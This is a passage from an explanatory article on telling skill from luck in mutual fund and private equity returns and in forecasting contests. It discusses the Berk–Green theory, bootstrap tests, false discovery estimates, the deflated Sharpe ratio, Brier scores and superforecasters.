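| Manager A at launch | 6.5 points | $500 million | 5.0 points | 1.5 points | 0 | $7.5 million |
| Manager A after the good year | 7.3 points | $583 million | 5.8 points | 1.5 points | 0 | $8.7 million |
| Manager B | 3.5 points | $200 million | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 0 | $3.0 million |

A has almost twice B's edge and has just had an excellent year, but investors should expect no margin from either fund in the second year. A test for persistence in these funds' returns would find none. The difference in skill appears in the size of the funds and the managers' income, because skill is scarce while investors' money is plentiful.

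This also offers a rational explanation for why investors chase past winners, which many economists had considered irrational. In the model, the winners' returns fail to persist because investors chase them. One good year also matters less as a record gets longer. By a fund's tenth year, investors should attribute only about 5% of an unexpected return to skill, so their money should respond more strongly to the returns of young funds. Good forecasters do tend to repeat their success in forecasting contests, where becoming more popular does not make their forecasts less accurate.

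Berk and Green's argument implies that managers may have skill even if returns do not persist, but it does not establish that they do. Returns would also not persist if no manager had skill, except through differences in cost. Berk and Green estimate that about 80% of managers have an edge larger than their fee on at least the first dollar they manage. But they reached this figure by choosing the distribution of skill that made their model roughly match how many funds survive and how investors' money responds to returns. If investors chase winners for some other reason, such as advertising or optimism, the estimate fails. The model also fits the survival of young funds better than that of old ones.

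The worst funds are a problem for the theory. If investors withdrew money from bad managers as readily as they give it to good ones, the bad managers' funds would shrink until their returns were normal again, but in Carhart's data the worst funds kept losing. This means some investors are slow to leave, though relatively little money is involved because these were also the smallest funds, averaging $50 million to $80 million.

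Farnsworth (2025) raises a more technical objection in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, arguing that the model mishandles changes in fund size caused by investment returns. A fund that gains 30% is larger than its ideal size before investors add or withdraw any money. Farnsworth proposes a different model, in which managers claim they can identify expected returns from public information and investors gradually learn whether they can. Investors still learn from performance in this model, so the dispute is more about how the mechanism works than about whether investors respond to records.

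Some evidence supports the idea that competition removes persistence. *What determines fund performance persistence?* reports that outside the United States, performance persists among both the best and the worst funds. It also cites earlier research in which managers' performance declined as new funds entered their sector, and managers with fewer rivals in their style had longer-lasting alpha. If past winners were only lucky, the number of rivals should make little difference to how long they keep winning.

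### Skill measured in dollars

If skill leads to larger funds instead of higher returns, a test for skill should take fund size into account. Berk and van Binsbergen multiply a fund's margin over its benchmark before fees by the amount of money in the fund, and call the result value added (*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, 2014; final journal version 2015). A manager who beats the benchmark by 1% on $10 billion adds $100 million, while one who beats it by 10% on $1 million adds $100,000.

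Their example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In Lynch's first five years, the fund beat its benchmark by 2% a month before fees, on average assets of about $40 million. In his last five years, the margin was 0.2% a month, but the fund had grown to more than $10 billion. In percentage terms, Lynch's edge had almost disappeared, which might suggest that his early success was luck. In dollars, the value he added rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

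Berk and van Binsbergen applied this measure to 5,974 American funds from 1977 to early 2011, including funds that held foreign shares. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, in 2000 dollars, but the median fund lost about $20,000 a month, and only 43% of funds were estimated to have added value. The average is positive because the funds that added value managed most of the money.

They then tested whether value added persists. They sorted funds into ten groups by the strength of the statistical evidence of value added up to a given date, then followed the groups for three to ten years. Funds in the top group went on to add about $2 million a month each. At almost every horizon, the top group beat the bottom group in more months than would be expected by chance. In Carhart's test, the differences between most groups had faded within a year.

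Investors seemed to recognize the better managers. When Berk and van Binsbergen ranked funds by current fee income instead of past value added, the groups' later results followed the ranking more consistently. Fees differ little between funds, so fee income mostly reflects how much money investors have entrusted to each one. But investors saw no clear gain from this. After fees, the average fund beat its benchmark by 0.03 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and funds' margins persisted very little. Berk and Green's theory predicts this outcome.

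How skilled managers appear depends on the benchmark. Carhart's average fund trailed its benchmark by about 1.8 percentage points a year after costs, which suggests that managers did not earn back what they charged. Berk and van Binsbergen studied a later period and compared each fund with the Vanguard index funds that investors could buy at the time. They object to benchmarks built from style portfolios because those portfolios ignore trading costs and because index funds for small or cheap companies became available only in the 1990s. They think a manager who bought cheap companies in 1980 deserves credit for discovering a strategy that few investors knew about. But that discovery gives an investor little reason to pay the manager today, since an index fund now offers the same style for a small fee.

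Their measure also includes the value active funds add by spreading investors' money across many stocks, as index funds also do. Excluding that diversification reduces value added by about half. The remaining half comes from stock-picking and market timing, and it still persists.

Fund size creates another difficulty, because large funds tend to stay large. If the benchmark's return is half a percentage point a year too low, a $10 billion fund will appear to add $50 million every year and a $100 million fund only $0.5 million. This gap will persist even if the managers are equally skilled. Berk and van Binsbergen obtained similar results with Carhart's four-factor model, which makes benchmark error a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because both benchmarks could be wrong in the same direction.

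Measuring skill in dollars doesn't shorten the wait for evidence about one fund either. A $10 billion fund with a true margin of 0.2 percentage points a year adds $20 million, but with a tracking error of five points, luck moves its result by about $500 million a year. The ratio is 0.04 whether measured in dollars or percentages, so the years-needed formula still gives 2,500 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Berk and van Binsbergen could find skill because they pooled thousands of funds over three decades. Even then, they measured the value added by the fund as a whole. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that this value comes from people alone, and that Fidelity's marketing may have helped Lynch's fund grow. They argue that marketing without skill would have added no value, because investors would have borne its cost.

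### Private equity

Money cannot flow as freely into private equity, where firms buy whole companies or finance young ones. A firm raises a fixed sum for each fund, closes it to new investors, and raises the next one a few years later. A successful firm can turn investors away and keep its funds small enough to preserve its edge.

Kaplan and Schoar (2005), in *Private Equity Performance*, found much stronger persistence in private equity than in mutual funds. Firms whose funds beat the industry tended to beat it again with their next fund, after fees. The most successful firms also grew proportionally less than others, as one would expect if they were limiting the size of their funds. It remains puzzling that they did not raise their fees enough to eliminate investors' advantage. Successive funds from the same firm overlap in time, so a good market for the firm's type of deal can improve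 the results of both.

*Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?* (2020), a later re-test by Harris, Jenkinson, Kaplan and colleagues, found that good funds still tended to follow good funds when judged by final results. But investors usually don't know those results when they decide whether to invest in a firm's next fund, because a fund takes ten years or more to sell all its investments and the firm raises money for the next one long before then. When Harris and colleagues used only the results that investors could see at the time of that fundraising, they found little or no persistence among buyout funds, which buy established companies. Persistence remained among venture capital funds, which back young companies.

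## How many fund managers are skilled: the dispute over luck in a large crowd

A test for persistence has to rank funds by their recent returns, and Fama and French point out in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010) that this ranking is largely noise. Economists can instead use each fund's whole history and check whether a large group of funds contains more outstanding records than luck alone would produce. Economists who have done this with nearly the same American funds have reached very different answers, from almost no skilled managers to a sizable minority.

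### How good the luckiest record looks

Suppose that no fund in a group has any skill and that each has a five-year record. Their information ratios will average about zero, but luck will spread them out with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The best ratio will be well above zero, and it will tend to be higher in a larger group. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, approximate the expected best of N independent ratios as

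expected best ≈ s × [0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratios, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability p. The bracket equals 1.57 for 10 funds, 2.53 for 100 and 3.26 for 1,000, so the expected best ratios are 0.70, 1.13 and 1.46. The luckiest of 100 unskilled funds would typically have a ratio that Grinold and Kahn rate as exceptional. With a tracking error of five percentage points, that fund would have beaten its benchmark by 5.7 points a year for five years.

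Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this idea into a test for a strategy that someone has picked from many candidates. An ordinary test compares the strategy's Sharpe ratio with zero. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) compares it with the best ratio that luck would be expected to produce:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + ((γ₄ − 1) / 4) × SR²)]

SR is the measured ratio per period, SR₀ is the expected best from luck, and n is the number of returns. Skewness (γ₃) and kurtosis (γ₄) have the same role as in the minimum track record, and Φ converts the result into a level of confidence. The code in *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) takes the number of candidates and the variance of their ratios as inputs, and an outside investor seldom has either.

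The table shows how the evidence of skill weakens if someone chose a strategy as the best of several candidates that differed only by luck. The example strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months, and its returns follow a bell curve.

| Candidates | Expected best ratio from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Chance that luck alone produces at least 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.04% |
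| 10 | 0.70 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 78% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% | 33% |

The record is nearly conclusive if there was only one candidate, but very weak evidence if there were 1,000. The deflated ratio is also strict, because a strategy has to beat the expected best by a clear margin to score highly. The best of 100 unskilled candidates would reach 1.5 only 4% of the time, yet the deflated ratio is 78%.

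Lopsided returns lower the figures further. With a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, the result for ten candidates falls from 95% to 92%. Similarity among candidates raises the figures, because a hundred versions of one strategy with slightly different settings have far fewer than a hundred separate chances to succeed by luck. Harvey (2013) instead applies a "haircut" to the reported Sharpe ratio to allow for multiple tests.

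Any such correction depends on a complete count of the candidates. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that read company news. The researchers logged every variant they evaluated and used the count to set the threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio. Some trading conditions they selected on 2025 data had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 that year but failed on data from January to July 2026. None of the strategies they had registered in advance passed the deflated Sharpe test after costs.

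### Simulating funds without skill

Researchers know roughly how many mutual funds there are, so they can compare all the records, not just the best one, with what luck would produce. The economist John Cochrane explains that luck should make the average returns of different funds vary by about their standard error, and that any further spread is evidence of skill. With a tracking error of five points a year, luck alone should give ten-year averages a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the actual standard deviation is two points, the true alphas must have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, because the variances of luck and skill add.

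That calculation is too simple for real funds, which have records of different lengths, returns that don't follow a bell curve, and many of the same stocks. Researchers therefore use a bootstrap, which simulates unskilled funds by reshuffling real returns:

1. Estimate each fund's alpha and its t-statistic from its monthly returns. Ranking by t-statistic keeps volatile funds and funds with short records from dominating the top places.
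2. Subtract the estimated alpha from each of the fund's monthly returns. The fund keeps its ups and downs, but its alpha is now exactly zero.
3. Draw months at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some months appear several times and others never. A fund that happens to draw many of its good months will look skilled.
4. Estimate every fund's t-statistic again from the drawn months, and rank the results.
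5. Repeat this thousands of times, then compare the highest and lowest t-statistics of the real funds with those of the simulated ones.

If luck explains the best records, the real funds near the top should have t-statistics similar to those of simulated funds at the same rank.

### A skilled minority or almost none

In *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005; final version 2006) applied a bootstrap to American stock funds from 1975 to 2002. Of 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns, 29 had an estimated alpha above ten percentage points a year after costs. Luck alone would have produced about nine such funds. Kosowski and colleagues concluded that the alphas of the top tenth of funds were extremely unlikely to be luck, and that a sizable minority of managers more than covered their costs.

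The skilled managers were mostly in growth funds, which buy companies with fast-rising profits, and the evidence of their skill was weaker after 1990. Unlike Carhart, Kosowski and colleagues also found that the best funds kept outperforming. They estimated that skilled managers at funds with alphas above four points a year added about $1.2 billion a year for investors in the five years to 2002, while underperforming funds lost at least $1.5 billion.

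Fama and French studied 3,156 funds from 1984 to 2006 and ran 10,000 simulations. The table gives their t-statistics, adjusted for the market, company size and how cheaply the stocks were priced.

| Rank among funds | Simulated funds, average | Real funds after fees | Real funds before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
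| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, the real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every rank. If every manager had been just skilled enough to cover costs, luck would have produced a better 90th percentile than the real one about nine times in ten. Yet investors would surely have considered the managers of funds around that percentile skilled, because those funds had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percentage points a year for as long as they were in the data.

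Only the top 3% of funds did about as well as the simulated ones. Fama and French think this group combines some skilled managers with bad managers who were extremely lucky. The group's estimated alpha after fees was about zero, so an investor could expect to do as well in a cheap index fund. The estimate became negative when Fama and French also adjusted for momentum.

Before fees, the best funds did better than luck would explain, and the worst did worse. To measure the spread of skill, Fama and French gave the simulated funds true alphas of varying sizes until their results resembled the real funds'. The best match was a standard deviation of 1.25 points a year, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.75. If so, about one fund in six would have a true alpha above 1.25 points a year before fees, and about one in forty above 2.5. Among larger funds, the standard deviation that best matched the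 top performers was only about 0.75 points.

These results also count against Berk and Green's prediction that investors' money will drive every fund's expected margin after costs to zero. As a group, the funds roughly matched the market before fees and trailed it by about one percentage point a year after fees. Fama and French argue that active investors as a whole cannot beat the market even before costs, because one active investor's gain is another's loss.

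### Why the two studies disagree

Fama and French reran their simulations on the earlier period to find out why Kosowski and colleagues got stronger results. The table shows how often the simulated 95th percentile fell below the real one, after fees and with momentum included. A figure near 100% is strong evidence of skill, while luck would typically produce 50%.

| Method | Simulations below the real 95th percentile |
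|---|---|
| Kosowski and colleagues, 1975–2002 | more than 99% |
| Their rules for choosing funds, but the same months drawn for every fund | 82% |
| Fama and French's rules for choosing funds as well | 68% |
| Fama and French's main test, 1984–2006 | 24% |

Fama and French's first change was to draw the same months for every fund, which preserves the correlation between funds. Kosowski and colleagues' main method draws a separate set of months for each fund. Funds that held the same technology stocks then no longer get lucky together, and luck largely averages out across the group. If 1,800 funds were independent, their 95th percentile would vary by only about 0.05 from one simulation to the next. The real funds' 95th percentile was 0.28 above the simulated average, which would then be overwhelming evidence of skill. When Fama and French used the same months for every fund, 18% of the simulations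 did better than the real funds.

The choice of funds also affects the result. Kosowski and colleagues required 60 months of returns, which excludes many funds that failed early. Fama and French required only eight months and ignored each fund's returns until the fund reached $5 million in assets. Companies often test several small funds privately and sell only those that do well, so the early returns of surviving funds can be misleading.

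The choice of years made the largest difference. Skilled managers may have lost their edge or left for hedge funds, and the arrival of many mediocre managers may have made the remaining skilled ones harder to detect. Errors in the earlier data could also explain part of the change.

*New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016), which compares the two methods on British funds, also found narrower margins of error with Kosowski and colleagues' method than with Fama and French's. The results were still similar in practice. Even before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck by Kosowski and colleagues' method, and all failed by Fama and French's.

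### How often the tests would find skill

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both bootstraps on funds whose skill they had set themselves. They took real returns, set every fund's alpha to zero, and then gave a few randomly chosen funds a positive alpha. This let them count how often each method detected real skill and how often it produced false positives.

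Kosowski and colleagues' method produced too many false positives. In a five-year sample where no fund had skill, a test that should have been wrong 5% of the time was wrong between 8.5% and 23% of the time, depending on the percentile. With data from 1984 to 2018, some tests designed to be wrong 10% of the time were wrong about 40% of the time.

Fama and French's method had the opposite problem, which came from funds with short records. They drew months from the whole period, including months when a fund did not exist. A fund with 23 months of returns might appear in one simulation with 42 and in another with only 11. With so few returns, luck can produce enormous t-statistics, which raise the threshold that real funds have to pass. Fama and French had expected funds with too many months to offset those with too few, but missing months enlarge the extreme t-statistics much more than extra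 months shrink them.

In Harvey and Liu's main example, 5% of funds had an information ratio of 0.75 over five years. Fama and French's original method detected the presence of skilled funds at most 15% of the time, even when allowed a 10% false alarm rate. Using only funds with complete records raised this to 22%. When 10% of funds had a ratio of 1.0, the best test still missed them about a third of the time.

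Much of this difficulty would remain even with a perfect method, because the few skilled funds are hard to distinguish from a much larger number of unskilled ones, some of which get lucky. In one version of the example, the best skilled fund had an average t-statistic of 2.94 and the best unskilled fund had 2.65. The highest estimated alpha typically belonged to an unskilled fund.

As with a test of one fund, a failure to find skill is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose an investor thinks it equally likely that 5% of funds have this much skill and that none do, and then a test with 22% power and a 10% false-alarm rate finds no skill. That result would occur 78% of the time if the skilled funds existed and 90% of the time if they didn't, so the investor's belief that they exist should fall only from 50% to 46%.

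Fama and French say that their simulations have power, and they have a good case for the question they study, because thousands of funds allow a fairly precise estimate of how widely true alphas vary across the industry. But the same data can be poor at detecting a few skilled managers among many with no skill, because so few funds hardly change the overall distribution.

Harvey and Liu recommend drawing the same months for every fund, as Fama and French did, but requiring at least 60 months of returns. Because that requirement excludes many short-lived funds, they also propose a version that accepts 12 months and discards simulated t-statistics that are implausible for the fund. With these changes, the evidence for skilled managers falls between what the two original studies found.

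### Counting the lucky funds

A bootstrap can show that some managers are skilled without showing how many. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many, using data on 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006. They call a fund skilled if its true alpha after costs is positive and unskilled if it is negative. The manager of a zero-alpha fund picks stocks just well enough to cover the fund's costs.

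Their method uses each fund's p-value, the chance that a fund with zero alpha would have an estimated alpha at least as far from zero as that fund's. The p-values of zero-alpha funds should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of skilled and unskilled funds should be close to 0. Barras and colleagues therefore assume that almost every fund with a high p-value has zero alpha. If 375 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5, about 375 more zero-alpha funds should have p-values below 0.5, so about 750 of the 1,000 funds should have zero alpha.

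The next step is to subtract the lucky funds from the apparent winners. At a 10% significance level, 5% of zero-alpha funds will appear skilled and 5% unskilled, so about 38 of the 750 zero-alpha funds will appear skilled. If 56 funds appear skilled in total, only about 18 of them are truly skilled. The false discovery rate, the expected share of funds declared skilled that are not, is about two-thirds.

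Barras and colleagues applied this method to the funds' full records and estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha after costs, 24.0% were unskilled, and 0.6% were skilled, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using data only up to early 1990, their estimate of the skilled share was 14.4%. After trading costs but before fees, 9.6% of funds had positive alphas over the full period, so fees took most of the value that skilled managers added.

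Skill was slightly more common over shorter periods. When Barras and colleagues divided the records into five-year pieces, 2.4% showed skill. Among the funds that attracted the most new money, the skilled share was 18% over the five years up to the inflow and 2.4% over the next five, a drop of the kind Berk and Green predict.

### Skilled funds that look average

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, object that many funds with a substantial alpha, positive or negative, still have high p-values. The average fund in their data has 180 months of returns, and its estimated alpha has a standard error of about two percentage points a year. A fund with a true alpha of two points a year therefore has an expected t-statistic of only about 1 after fifteen years, which is consistent with the years-needed formula.

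About a third of funds with alphas of plus or minus two points will have a p-value above 0.5. The method counts each of these as a zero-alpha fund and then doubles the count, so it wrongly places about 65% of all funds with such alphas in the zero-alpha group. The figure is 90% for alphas of one point and still about 30% for alphas of 3.5 points.

Barras and colleagues had tested their method in simulations and found it accurate, but they gave each fund 32 years of data and set the skilled and unskilled funds' alphas more than three points above or below zero. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou simulated a less favorable case, in which 6% of funds had zero alpha, 86% had an alpha of minus one point and 7.5% had an alpha of plus one. The method estimated that 80% had zero alpha, 20% were unskilled and practically none were skilled. Barras and colleagues found close to the same proportions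 in the real data, so their results could come from an industry of mostly zero-alpha funds or from one with hardly any.

A larger sample of funds does not correct the systematic error in estimates of how many managers are skilled. Longer records help, but in a simulation where all nonzero alphas were plus or minus one point, even 200 years of data were not enough for accurate estimates. Correlated returns also make the estimates several times more variable.

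The published results contain another sign of the problem. Fees average about one point a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alpha after fees, at least 75% should have a positive alpha before fees, but the method finds that only about 10% do.

These results don't imply that skilled managers are common. The simulation with 86% unskilled funds resembles Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou's estimates from real data. If those estimates are right, most of the funds wrongly classified as having zero alpha actually have negative alpha, and the original study's overall picture of the industry was too favorable.

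Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020), in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*, replied that the bias is much smaller under other reasonable assumptions. After they extended the data to 2018, the chance of misclassifying a fund with a two-point alpha fell from 65% to 32%, though the method would still miss about a third of such skilled managers. They now advise anyone using the method in finance to check first how it performs on data like their own, especially when the sample is small.

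### Finding the skilled managers

An investor can know that skilled managers exist without knowing who they are. Kosowski and colleagues, who found the most skill, estimated that half of the managers with alphas above seven points a year over at least five years were merely lucky. About nine of their 29 best funds were lucky, and the returns didn't show which ones.

Investors can still buy a group of promising funds. Each January from 1980 to 2006, Barras and colleagues chose funds from the top of the ranking, requiring more extreme records when they estimated that more of the top funds were lucky. This portfolio earned a statistically significant alpha of 1.45 percentage points a year, more than a portfolio that always bought the top tenth. It is the best evidence in these studies that past returns can help an investor choose funds, although skilled managers seem to have been more common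 when the period began.

Fama and French put the spread of true alphas before fees at 1.25 points and the typical standard error of one fund's estimate at about 3.4 points. On these figures, skill accounts for only about 12% of the variance among measured alphas. An investor could therefore expect a fund with a typical record to earn back a one-point fee only if it had beaten its benchmark by about eight points a year before fees. If the standard error were 1.4 points, a margin of a little over two points would be enough, but a typical fund would take about 32 years to reduce its standard error that far.

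## The view that forecasting contests reveal skill in a few hundred questions

A fund's yearly return combines all of its manager's decisions into one number. Forecasting contests score each answer separately, and a contestant can answer a hundred questions in a season. People who run these contests argue that this cuts the wait for evidence of skill from decades to a few years or less.

### Many small bets

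The arithmetic behind this argument comes from investing. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, reviews a rule that Richard Grinold published in 1989:

IR = IC × √BR

IC, the information coefficient, measures skill per bet. It is the correlation between a manager's forecasts and the actual results. BR, or breadth, is the number of independent bets a year. A manager who makes four times as many bets of the same quality doubles the information ratio, which cuts the wait to a quarter. Putting Grinold's rule into the years-needed formula gives the number of bets, however long they take:

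bets needed for a t-statistic of 2 = 4 / IC²

For even-money bets, the coefficient is the share of bets won minus the share lost.

| Bets won | Skill per bet (IC) | Bets needed | Years at 20 bets a year | Years at 2,500 bets a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.75% | 0.015 | 17,800 | 890 | 7 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 2,500 | 125 | 1 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 400 | 20 | under 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 100 | 5 | under 0.1 |

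A manager who wins 52% of 2,500 independent bets a year has an information ratio (IR) of 2. The manager's expected t-statistic reaches 2 after one year, and two years give an 80% chance of passing the significance test. A manager with an IR of 0.4 needs 49 years for the same chance.

The Medallion fund, which the American firm Renaissance Technologies runs mainly for its own staff, is the best-known market example. Whyte (2020) reports in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* that it averaged returns of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, without a losing year. Medallion holds thousands of short-term positions, some for a week or two and others for much less. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades.

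Luck is an implausible explanation for 31 winning years. A strategy whose average return is half its yearly standard deviation would have about a 1 in 90,000 chance of such a run. If the average return were twice the standard deviation, the chance would be about one in two. But outside investors cannot benefit, because the fund has been closed to them since 1993. It pays out its profits to stay at around $10 billion, which fits Berk and Green's argument that an edge shrinks as a fund grows.

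Medallion's record is also weak evidence about the firm's other decisions. In 2018, Medallion returned 76%, while two Renaissance funds that accept outside money and use different strategies returned 8.5% and 3.2%.

Grinold's rule depends on the bets being independent. Menchero warns that many practitioners treat the number of stocks in a portfolio as its breadth, which overstates the IR if the stocks tend to beat or trail the benchmark together. He credits Ding and Martin (2015) with showing that shared risk limits the ratio. Suppose a manager's IC averages 0.05 but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1, because one economic factor affects many of the bets. The IR is then 0.35 with 100 stocks and 0.48 with 1,000, and it cannot exceed 0.5 however many stocks are added.

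### Luck and skill in the Brier score

Each forecasting question is like a small bet, and MacKay shows how much of the score comes from luck. Let p be the true probability of an event, q the forecast, and X the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The Brier score on one question is then the sum of three parts:

(q − X)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(X − p)

The first part is uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. The third is luck, which averages zero over many questions and has a standard deviation of |1 − 2q| × √(p(1 − p)) on a single question. This third part is always zero for someone who answers 50% every time.

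The forecaster in MacKay's earlier comparison, who is ten points off on even bets, has a penalty of 0.01 and luck of 0.1 on each question. Over N questions, the average penalty stays at 0.01 and the luck shrinks to 0.1/√N. The luck equals the penalty after 100 questions and is half of it after 400, so this forecaster's chance of beating someone who knows the true odds falls from 16% after 100 questions to 2% after 400.

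Nobody knows the true odds, so a real contest can only compare forecasters with one another. If q and q′ are two people's forecasts, the difference between their scores on a question is (q − q′)(q + q′ − 2X). MacKay uses this to show that the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of at most

δ / √N

where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their forecasts. For two people who typically differ by ten points, the limit over 100 questions is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is fairly good evidence that one is better.

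MacKay won the World Cup contest by 0.002, which falls far short of this standard. The runner-up was MacKay's head of department, who had just submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay thinks the contest could place the leading players only to within three to five ranks.

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random. The second column of the table gives some of his results. The third gives an estimate, from MacKay's formula, of how many such questions would make the expected gap twice its standard deviation.

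| Errors of the two forecasters | Chance that the better one wins over 100 questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 points | 87% | 270 |
| 5 and 10 points | 77% | 600 |
| 10 and 15 points | 78% | 560 |
| 10 and 20 points | 92% | 150 |
| 20 and 25 points | 76% | 540 |

A few hundred questions are therefore enough to separate forecasters whose errors differ by ten points, and a five-point difference takes somewhat more. At 100 questions a season, detecting the ten-point difference usually takes less than three seasons, and detecting the five-point difference usually takes five or six.

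Forecasters who make similar mistakes are easier to compare, because much of their luck cancels out. If the forecasters with errors of 10 and 15 points always miss in the same direction, telling them apart takes only about 43 questions instead of 560. Investors get the same advantage when they subtract a benchmark that moves with the fund.

### Why the winner is seldom the best forecaster

Aldous then simulated a contest with 300 people, whose errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

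In the simplest case, all 100 questions are even bets. A perfect forecaster answers 50% every time and scores a total of exactly 25, where lower is better. Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Someone who answers 30% or 70% averages 29, with a standard deviation of 1.8. In a contest with hundreds of such people, a few will happen to err toward the actual outcomes. Aldous expects a winning score of about 23, which a perfect forecaster cannot reach by answering 50% every time.

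The paradox weakens when even the best contestants make large errors. When contestants' errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, the winner usually came from the more accurate part of the field, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also warns that the model assumes independent errors. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so they probably produce fewer lucky outliers.

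A contest can rank the whole field well even if it is bad at picking the single best forecaster. In Aldous's first simulation, where the winner was often mediocre, differences in skill should account for about 78% of the variance in scores. For fund alphas, the figure is about 12%, using Fama and French's estimates. But the 78% depends on a very wide range of ability. If errors range only from 10 to 20 points, skill accounts for about a third of the variance after 100 questions and two-thirds after 400.

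Prizes can make winning even weaker evidence of skill. MacKay points out that when only first place counts, contestants who are slightly behind near the end have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts and hope to get lucky. While leading in 2010, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities for the last few matches to protect the lead. Collecting all forecasts in advance prevents both tactics.

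### Experts and superforecasters

The early evidence on human forecasters was discouraging. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals to estimate the chances of political events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. According to the publisher's description of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing over the twenty-year study.

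Some forecasters may be skilled even if the average forecaster is poor, and the same is true of mutual funds. Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas were less overconfident than those who relied on one big theory. But identifying good forecasters requires scoring their forecasts, and Tetlock (2014) argues in *Forecasting Tournaments* that public debate offers "lots of rhetorical cover" for hiding failed forecasts.

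A much larger test began in 2011, when IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored a contest between five university teams. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, report that the contest ran until 2015 and attracted more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project.

Mellers and colleagues analyzed 743 of the participants over the first two seasons, which lasted about nine months each. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. They made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Many were updates to earlier forecasts, and everyone forecast the same events, so the evidence about any one person came from at most 199 outcomes.

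Mellers and colleagues found that individual skill at political forecasting was "surprisingly consistent over time". If forecasters were right when their existing opinions happened to match events, as sceptics had argued, those who did well on some questions should have done no better than others on the rest. The best forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge, and they updated their forecasts more often. These links are useful evidence of skill, because luck would not be expected to favour people who had scored well on tests before the contest.

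After the first year, the project also placed the top 2% of performers, whom it called superforecasters, together in elite teams. Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that these teams significantly outperformed all the other groups. If the original ranking had been pure luck, the group should have fallen to the average in the next season, and only about 2% of its members should have reached the top 2% again. If skill had accounted for half the variance in first-year scores, the group should have lost about half its lead.

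*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters as a group did not regress to the mean for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. This is strong evidence against pure luck. Funds have no comparable record of repeat success after fees.

But the result is too good to come from lasting individual skill alone, because some of the people chosen must have been lucky the first time. Something must have made up for the loss of that luck, and the elite teams are an obvious candidate. When Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work in teams or alone, those in teams were more accurate, and training in probability also helped. Members of the elite teams also shared news and questioned one another more than other participants. The 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly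 discovered and partly created".

A better test of individual skill would have left a random half of the top performers working alone. Aldous similarly questions whether one season's ranking identifies ability well, and notes that if it doesn't, the case for training is stronger. The group's results also don't show how many individuals stayed at the top, because a group's average can hold steady while its members change places. The record is therefore a more reliable guide for hiring a whole team of superforecasters than for hiring one of them.

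### Questions that share a cause

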